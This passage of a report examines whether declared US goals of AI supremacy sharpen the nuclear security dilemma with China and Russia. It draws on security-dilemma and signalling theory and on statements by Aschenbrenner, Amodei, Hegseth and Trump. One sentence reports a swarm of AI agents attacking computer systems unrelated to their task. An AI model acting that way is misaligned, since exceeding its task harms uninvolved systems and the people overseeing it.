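# Declared goals of AGI supremacy and the security dilemma among nuclear states

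## What are a security dilemma and a secure second strike?

American officials, government commissions and the heads of AI companies have publicly said that the United States should gain a commanding lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them have named decisive military advantage as the purpose. A supremacy declaration is a statement that calls for a commanding or decisive lead in advanced AI and names or plainly implies a military use for that lead. Nuclear-armed governments, above all those of China and Russia, have to judge what such a statement means for their own safety.

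A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so that both end up worse off though neither wanted a conflict. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz began with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each must worry about attack or domination, so each acquires power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins. This can happen even if no group is greedy. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists building arms, putting forces on alert and forming alliances as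 three typical steps that set off the process between modern states.

Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached a similar idea by studying past wars. In a 1950 lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Historians writing much later, he argued, often find that both sides were half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a predicament had set them at cross-purposes. A year later he gave this predicament a psychological cause. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) summarise it in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, a government knows that it means no harm and so fails to grasp how its precautions could frighten anyone else. This matters for declarations of AGI supremacy because a speaker who takes American good intentions for granted will find it hard to understand how they sound in Beijing.

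Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gives the fullest account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which he illustrates with the navies of the years before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet strong enough to do that could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade would be at the mercy of the British fleet, which the British tended to overlook.

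Why do two peaceful governments not simply agree to stop? Jervis answered with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest go hungry. Put in terms of armaments, every state ranks the outcomes in the same order:

1. everyone disarms;
2. it is armed while the others are not;
3. everyone arms;
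4. it is disarmed while the others are armed.

Every state would most like all of them to disarm, but each will disarm only if it expects the others to do so. Jervis thought that the fear of being disarmed while others are armed drives the dilemma most. A state that could survive a surprise can wait to see what its rival does, while one that could not has to act on early and ambiguous signs. He cited the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

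Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security dilemma" for cases of real uncertainty. A government first faces a dilemma of interpretation, which is whether the other state is arming to protect itself or to change the existing order to its own advantage. It then faces a dilemma of response, which is whether to deter or to reassure. Once it concludes that the other state is a definite threat, the uncertainty is gone, and Booth and Wheeler call the situation a strategic challenge instead. If that conclusion is mistaken and makes the two states enemies, Booth and Wheeler call the result a security paradox. A rival that takes a declared goal of AGI supremacy at face value may regard the question of interpretation as closed.

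### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma varies, and that two variables account for much of the variation.

One factor is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than holding one's own. This depends partly on whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack, which mostly affects arms races. It also depends on whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. Before 1914, the quick victories of Bismarck's Prussia had persuaded most European leaders that offence was dominant. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, once war looked likely, felt strong pressure to move first. Their belief governed their behaviour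 even though it was false, as trenches and machine guns later showed.

The other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them threatens nobody. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning by what it buys. But the difference is often hidden. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis took the more moderate view that some weapons are useful almost only for defence, though almost none are useful only for attack.

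Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offensive and defensive. "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense," Jervis wrote. When neither side can protect its cities, each holds back because it expects retaliation. A state that could protect its people, by shooting missiles down or destroying them before launch, could threaten others without that restraint. Jervis therefore classed the submarine missiles of the 1970s, which were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, as defensive, and equipment for hunting submarines as potentially offensive.

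Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds and gave a nuclear example of each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles and aim them at each other's missiles. | A dilemma exists, but both sides can be reasonably secure. Both rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each. |
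| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on submarines, and each can find the other's. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on submarines, and neither can find the other's. |

Advanced AI seems to belong in the upper row. A data centre that runs drug research can also analyse satellite images, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which it was for.

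### Second strike and the vocabulary of nuclear targeting

A second strike depends less on how many warheads a state owns than on how many would survive an attack. Governments protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads them among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that travel by road, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that as long as two nuclear powers can both retaliate with unacceptable damage, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

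This condition, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, is called mutual vulnerability. The United States and Russia are the standard example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, pointed out in the same interview that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. American leverage over Russia still has firm limits, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over matters it cares about enough.

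Jervis argued that mutual vulnerability has the same effect as a world in which defence is dominant. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time. Protecting that capability costs much less than trying to overcome it, so neither side has to respond to every increase in the other's arsenal. In a crisis, neither side gains by striking first.

Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Whether a warhead is a counterforce weapon depends on whether planners assign it to a target such as a missile silo or to one such as a capital. Missiles that carry several accurate warheads suit counterforce because each missile can threaten several silos, and many arms controllers of the 1970s opposed them for that reason.

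The most ambitious use of counterforce is a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's entire nuclear force before it can be used. Damage limitation is the more modest policy of being able to destroy enough of that force to reduce the harm it could do. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and an attacker destroys 240 on the ground and intercepts 30 of the remaining 60. The 30 that still land would cause a catastrophe, but a smaller one than 300 would. The attacker's planners may consider this capability prudent, but the rival sees that it could lose most of its deterrent. According to Jervis, this misunderstanding arises easily because a state that knows it would not expand even if its cities were safe is likely to assume that others will not mind its efforts to protect them.

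Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. For example, satellites detect missiles rising from an opponent's territory, and a president orders a launch in the half hour or so before they arrive. This keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could start the war that the policy was meant to deter. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait for proof that the attack is real.

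### Three ways to undo a second strike

Lalwani set out three routes by which a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

The most direct way to undermine a secure second strike is to find the weapons and destroy them. The attack must be nearly perfect. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker a meaningful victory. Submarines' ability to survive has varied over time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean.

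An attacker could instead disable nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. Missiles that survive are useless if the order never reaches them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that, as far as is publicly known, only the president can order an American launch, so an assassination might weaken the country's ability to retaliate until the chain of command was clear again.

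The remaining route is to intercept the missiles that survive. The administration of George W. Bush presented its missile defence system as protection against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea, but Booth and Wheeler report that critics considered it together with American offensive weapons. A defence that could never stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might stop the missiles left after an American first strike. The three routes therefore reinforce each other, and a rival's planners have to consider them together. Whether AI could make any of them feasible against a real arsenal is disputed.

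### AGI and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far beyond people in nearly every domain. These definitions give an outside government little to observe. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, there will probably be no equivalent for superintelligence, and either side's intelligence services are unlikely to be able to tell when the threshold has been crossed.

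A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Goldstein and Salib imagine a state whose AGI disables every other nuclear arsenal, allowing it to demand tribute or annex territory as it pleased. If the arsenals stay intact, they expect that the leading state might win proxy wars and dominate distant regions, but that invading a nuclear power's own territory would remain too dangerous. A richer economy or a better conventional army would therefore not give a state a decisive advantage over Russia or China unless those countries also lost their second strike. A speaker who calls for such an advantage may be thinking of growth, science or cyber defence, but a Russian or Chinese planner can still reasonably interpret this as a plan to escape retaliation.

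This report examines the claim that announcing the pursuit of a decisive advantage can alarm a rival before any such capability exists, and several of these writers allow for that possibility. Booth and Wheeler define the security paradox as something that states provoke through "words or actions". Jervis thought that foreign beliefs about the value of nuclear superiority, including to some extent Soviet ones, came largely from the American strategic debate. Goldstein and Salib expect governments to harden their arsenals as soon as AGI seems about to threaten them, without waiting for proof. The Modern War Institute's essay suggests that American officials temper sweeping talk of AI wonder weapons because it could worsen a nuclear competition with two peers. These are arguments from theory and judgement, and none of the writers measured how a rival government reacted to a particular statement.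 The claim holds only if declarations add to the alarm that China and Russia would feel anyway from what their intelligence services learn about American chips, data centres and weapons programmes.

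## What has the United States said about AI supremacy, and whose words do rivals notice?

Between 2024 and late 2026, American calls for AI supremacy came from an essayist, a company chief executive, a congressional commission, a cabinet secretary and a president, who had very different amounts of power. Most wanted economic leadership, or military advantage in general terms. Few connected AI with a rival's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib wrote in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence was "generally absent" from discussions of military AGI.

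### An essayist and a company head

One of the few exceptions they named was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the online essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its essay on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, draws on the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner expected automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

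Aschenbrenner extended the claim to nuclear forces, writing that the advantage would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". His examples cover every route to disabling a second strike that Lalwani described: sensors that find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces and cut off their command, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. These examples are conjecture, and he did not work out how far such sensors could reach or how the drones would get to a submarine at sea. Goldstein and Salib were unsure that he was right. They pointed out that nuclear weapons are simple devices that nobody can hack directly because they are not on a network, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries.

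Aschenbrenner commanded no forces and controlled no budget, but a Chinese reader could find in his essay a sequence of events running from an American lead to the terms on which China would give up the race. The United States would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the Americans would "decisively win", when China could no longer refuse. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept American rules against the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner recognized that rivals might try to sabotage Western projects before that point, and he wrote that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

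Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed something less drastic in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI". The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". Next, according to a summary in the newsletter Nonzero, it would share the technology with countries that agreed to support its strategy of promoting democracy.

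Critics answered quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that if the United States raced China to AGI, only the machines would win. Nonzero objected that withholding chips from China gave it less reason to refrain from invading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The sentences both critics quoted make military superiority an explicit aim, which is enough for a supremacy declaration, but they do not extend that superiority to nuclear arsenals.

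### From a commission's advice to Pentagon orders

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, explicitly named AGI as a goal. It recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology. It also asked the secretary of defense to give AI supplies the priority rating that the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent orders. The commission used the Manhattan Project as a model for a crash programme and made no claim about what AGI would do to existing arsenals. But the project built the first atomic bombs, so a foreign reader could take the comparison as a reference to a weapon that the United States used in war three weeks after first testing it.

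Donald Trump's administration preferred the word "dominance". Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025, made it American policy to keep and extend the country's worldwide "dominance" in AI. The stated purposes were people's well-being, a competitive economy and the country's security, in that order. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described a race for "global dominance" whose winner would "reap broad economic and military benefits". Both documents put prosperity before military power, and neither made a claim about rivals' nuclear forces.

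Pete Hegseth, whose title the administration had changed from secretary of defense to secretary of war, directed his department to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance" in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January. He addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders and all the combatant commanders, including the head of Strategic Command, who is responsible for American nuclear forces.

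Hegseth set up seven projects, each under a single leader who must show progress monthly. In one, Agent Network, AI agents are to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to speed up "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to follow the first seven. Hegseth referred to an "AI arms race" and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

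The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but two details could worry a suspicious reader. Hegseth described Project Grant in a single line, as a change in deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", and did not explain whether he meant nuclear deterrence. He also mentioned a classified annex with further efforts. Neither detail is evidence of a plan against anyone's deterrent, but Hegseth can give the armed forces orders, and both details leave foreign analysts with the dilemma of interpretation that Booth and Wheeler described.

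Trump has mostly spoken of winning and leading, without naming a military purpose. On 13 September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal agencies, though its name resembles that of a military service. Its job, in Trump's words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Foreign governments may give that choice more weight than the name.

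Trump's remarks in November were about regulation. Early in the month, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In these remarks, Trump treated a lead over China as something to protect but did not say what the United States would use it for.

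### Authority and clarity

| Speaker | Control over forces or budgets | Advantage sought | Claim about a rival's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | None | Decisive military advantage | Superintelligence could probably destroy them pre-emptively |
| Amodei, October 2024 | None, though his company later held a Pentagon contract | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies | None in the entente passage |
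| Review Commission, November 2024 | Advises Congress, which sets budgets | Getting AGI first | None, though the model is the atomic bomb programme |
| White House, July 2025 | Directs federal agencies | Economic and military benefits | None |
| Hegseth, January 2026 | Gives orders to the armed forces and spends what Congress provides | Military dominance | None |
| Trump, autumn 2026 | Commander-in-chief | World leadership in superintelligence | None |

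Aschenbrenner was the one speaker who described a disarming first strike, and he had no power to carry it out. The officials who have that power did not mention one, so attributing his scenario to the American government goes beyond the record. But their silence gives a Chinese or Russian planner little reassurance, because governments rarely publish such plans and "dominance" is broad enough to include them. The planner might also read Aschenbrenner as a guide to what the officials mean. No official statement of these years ruled out that reading by saying that American dominance in AI would not extend to other countries' nuclear deterrents.

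### How Amodei changed his position

Amodei has publicly revised his views, so a rival trying to learn what American companies intend would have had to follow those changes. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he favoured "arming democracies with the tools needed to defeat autocracies", but within limits, because a democratic government might turn the same tools on its own people. He warned that if one country's military controlled very powerful AI and others had nothing comparable, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". At the time, he called himself "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described AI models as "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

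The larger change came in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now wanted companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Under his three-step plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

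Amodei's position on China changed less. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could become able to "militarily dominate democracies". He now presented military superiority as something to deny to China, whereas in 2024 he had presented it as something for democracies to gain. His practical advice was much the same. He still wanted to keep chips from China and expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In Bauschard's summary of the argument, democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

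Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepted that the United States could not stop while China continued, but objected that Amodei never said what a lead consists of. China might have better robots while America had better models, and turning a good model into a fleet of drones takes factories, minerals and supply chains. This objection applies to nearly every statement in the table. If the speaker does not say which capability the lead is in, how large it should be and how long it should last, a rival has to guess, and military planners tend to guess cautiously.

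In November Amodei restated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had arranged with China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had already questioned this combination in comments to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

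### Whom Beijing and Moscow answered

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Guo was answering a question at a regular press conference, so his answer shows that the ministry had a reply to an American company head, but not that it chose to single him out.

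The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party, went further without being asked, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Its separate report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China and quoted both the sentence about widening America's lead and Amodei's statement that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that the two positions contradicted each other.

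The people interviewed for the Global Times article disagreed about whom Amodei spoke for. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. Xiang said Amodei also reflected the views of certain American officials, and the newspaper gave Bessent as an example. The difference matters for the security dilemma because readers who take his words as official policy may start to prepare for an attack, which they have little reason to fear if they think he is trying to sell a product. The article's criticisms concerned chips, models and containment, and the interviewees did not present the essay as a threat to China's nuclear forces.

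In September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this further proof of a "pursuit of technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. This was stronger language than the foreign ministry used about Amodei, and the threat depended on American actions rather than statements.

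China responded much more mildly to Trump. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that on 26 September, two days after the planned date of his meeting with Xi Jinping, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his adoption of the term "super intelligence". Taken literally, the term is more ambitious than "AI", but the ministry may have seen only a change of vocabulary, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel so soon after the two leaders were due to meet. A government's public tone is a poor measure of its alarm, since diplomats have more reason to be polite to a president than to a businessman.

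Victor Gao, a vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, has been blunter than any ministry, saying that China will never allow any country to have AI dominance. He once interpreted for Deng Xiaoping and often defends Chinese policy on foreign television, but he holds no government office. His remark is evidence that the idea is acceptable in public debate in China, but it does not commit the Chinese government, just as Aschenbrenner's essay does not commit the US government.

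There is much less evidence from Russia. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) came out three days after the Global Times report, and the article's summary matches the Chinese newspaper's opening almost word for word. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was passing on a Chinese complaint about an American company head. This is some evidence of shared messaging between the two countries, but very little evidence of what the Russian general staff thinks of American AI.

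In these exchanges, Chinese officials and state media responded to Amodei, Trump, Bessent and the security agencies, but not to Aschenbrenner, Hegseth or the Review Commission. Most of the replies date from September 2026, when Amodei's essay was news and a summit was approaching, and officials at press briefings respond to whatever journalists ask about, so the replies are a poor guide to who matters over the long run. A military planner would have more reason to study Hegseth's memorandum than a chief executive's essay, and Chinese military researchers who write about AI and nuclear survival use sources other than the daily news.

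### When a company head sounds like the state

The plainest reason a foreign government might take the head of a private company for a voice of the American state is that the company works for the armed forces. Anthropic has had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir, which supplies software to defence and security agencies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that critics raised both when Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI. When he calls for military superiority, he is recommending a policy that his company's products could help carry out.

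Hegseth's memorandum gives an analyst in Beijing further grounds. He listed America's computing power, its "model innovation" and its capital markets among the country's "core asymmetric advantages", so he counted the companies as part of American military strength. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which would make new commercial models military equipment too. He also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that a supplier could not forbid particular military uses. A company head's promise that his models will serve only defensive ends would then do little to reassure a rival, because the Pentagon would decide how they were used.

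Company heads also move in official circles. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would attend the state dinner for Xi. The press often presents companies and government together, as in the headline of Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026), which the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post ran in July. Amodei likewise links companies to government when he writes of "CCP-associated projects", a phrase that treats the work of Chinese developers as an instrument of their state. Chinese readers may see the work of American companies the same way.

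Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, suggested to the Global Times that the companies gain from the confusion. Once people believe AI will decide national security, he said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which makes it more important to policymakers and more valuable to investors. If Liu is right, company heads have a commercial motive to talk like statesmen, and they do not bear the consequences if a rival state takes them seriously.

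In Amodei's case, the reading was wrong on important points. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly in early 2026 over limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models. In September, the day after Amodei asked for a slower pace, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. An analyst who had taken the essay for American policy would have expected Washington to restrain its own companies. The essay's part about staying ahead of China was closer to what the president was saying.

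## Why would a declared aim make a rival feel less safe?

A public statement can affect a rival's safety only through what the rival believes, because it adds no missiles or data centres. The argument that it does so has three steps. First, the statement makes the rival think it more likely that the speaker wants to expand its power at others' expense. Second, the rival expects a greater loss if the danger is real and it has not prepared. Third, once that expected loss outweighs the burden of preparing, the rival arms, looks for allies or puts its forces on alert. The argument fails if the rival disbelieves the statement, already assumed the worst, or can do nothing useful about the danger.

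Words alone have had this effect before. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It moved no troops and made no public commitment. Yet the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought the reply had created a "new situation", and a Russian diplomat later wrote that it led his government to drop the idea of declaring war. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) treats the episode as a puzzle because most theories of how states communicate implied that such a reply could not change anyone's mind. However, the German reply concerned one possible war, while a declared goal of AGI supremacy usually makes no particular demand of anyone.

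### The argument applied to AI

Nathan Robinson applied this reasoning to AI in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs response to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma and makes the danger he fears more likely by stressing hostility towards China over cooperation. The word "entente" reminded Robinson of the alliances before 1914, when a local conflict could draw in two armed blocs. He also thought Amodei should have asked whether China is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic, since a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries.

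Robinson cites no Chinese official or planner who became more afraid after reading Amodei, so his essay states the argument without testing it. Part of his case also fits the theory badly. A security dilemma in Herz's sense needs two states that would both prefer to live in peace, but Robinson argues that the United States is more aggressive than China, and lists its invasions and support for coups. If he is right, a declared American aim would still lead China to arm, but China's fears would be well founded.

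Other critics of the AI race put less weight on declared goals. Nonzero's warning about Taiwan concerned actions, namely export controls, and Goldstein and Salib started from what AGI might do to an arsenal. Whether a declaration adds to such fears depends partly on when states believe each other.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that does the speaker no harm if it is false. A costly signal is an act or commitment that a state with the opposite intentions would lose too much by imitating. In Trager's example, a message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal if the receiver learns something from the sender's willingness to pay. A message that is free to send but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is still cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount.

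In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments distrust each other's words because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he described two ways around this problem. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops.

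American declarations of AI supremacy vary considerably by this standard. Aschenbrenner's essay was cheap talk. A president who promises voters dominance ties his hands somewhat, because giving up the goal would look like defeat. Hegseth's memorandum comes closest to a sunk cost because it set deadlines and assigned project leaders, but the department incurs the cost only when it spends the money.

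Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, worked out when costly signals can build trust. In his model, which he developed in articles and a 2005 book, neither of two states knows whether the other is benign or hostile. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give it these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
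| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other state does. A benign state wants to cooperate, but only with another benign state. Its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. If benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) and refusing has an expected payoff of *t*, so a benign state should cooperate when *t* is at least one half.

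Kydd's solution is to play two rounds, with lower stakes in the first. If the first-round stakes are very low, hostile states also cooperate, to lure the other into trusting them when more is at stake. If the stakes are very high, even benign states won't risk cooperating. Somewhere in between, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, states more generally that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A verbal promise of good intentions is like a first round with no stakes, since any state can make one.

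Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, medium stakes helped benign players recognise each other, but players cooperated less often than the theory implied. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, whereas in Kydd's model benign states can always find stakes low enough to begin. If governments behave like these players, a declaration that lowers trust could do damage that later reassurance only partly repairs.

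### Why a hostile statement may be easier to believe

A government that plans to attack has good reason to sound peaceful, because a trusting victim stays unprepared. A harmless government also sounds peaceful, so a promise of good intentions tells a listener very little. But a harmless government has less reason to sound hostile, since it would alarm its neighbours and gain nothing from them, so a listener can infer that a government that talks of dominating others probably means it.

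In Trager's model, a threat made only in words is informative because the rival may respond by arming, changing allies or striking first. A determined state may accept those risks, but one that cares little about the dispute will not. Russia took Germany's reply in 1876 seriously because Germany gave it despite expecting it to damage their relations.

But an aggressor also has reason to keep quiet. Trager found that a determined state may hide its resolve to catch its opponent unprepared, even when the opponent would have given way if it had known. A government planning to destroy China's nuclear forces would value surprise very highly, but it might announce that it was seeking the means because it could not acquire them in secret. A programme on the scale that the Review Commission proposed needs money from Congress, and its supporters have to make a public case for it. On this view, a declaration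 is a by-product of raising money for the race and was never meant as a message to Beijing.

Bargaining gives even a moderate government a reason to sound hostile. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a state in a dispute over something both sides want may exaggerate how far apart they are to win more concessions. An American negotiator who wanted China to accept limits on AI might therefore talk up American dominance, and a Chinese reader who recognised the tactic would discount the talk. But Yoder adds that the greediest states often reveal their aims, or inflate them, because they would rather press for gains at once than spend time winning trust. Declared ambition is therefore sometimes sincere, though a state that stays silent may not have good intentions either.

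Yoder concludes that states find it harder to reassure a rival than to show resolve, partly because power shifts. A state may cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, so its present conduct is a poor guide to its future intentions. China would have this reason to doubt an American promise to respect its nuclear deterrent, because the United States would be making the promise before it had an AI that could threaten that deterrent. The same shift makes a state's threats more credible, since a state becomes more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

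Restraint is also risky for a peaceful state. If the United States slowed its military AI work to reassure China, it would be more vulnerable if China turned out to be hostile. Even a peaceful American government might therefore refuse to slow down, and China could not easily tell whether the government refusing was peaceful or aggressive.

It is also hard for a rival to tell which issue a state's behaviour is about. A state with hostile aims wants its rival to think that any uncooperative behaviour concerns something the rival cares little about. When the White House wrote of AI dominance, it put prosperity before military power. That order may reflect its priorities, but a government that wanted military control would also have reason to use it.

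### Boasting for an audience at home

Many American speakers were probably not thinking about China's reaction when they called for supremacy. Officials seeking funding have reason to present a programme as a race the country must win. Politicians gain votes by promising the country will lead. Company heads have investors to impress, as Liu Shaoshan and Robinson both noted.

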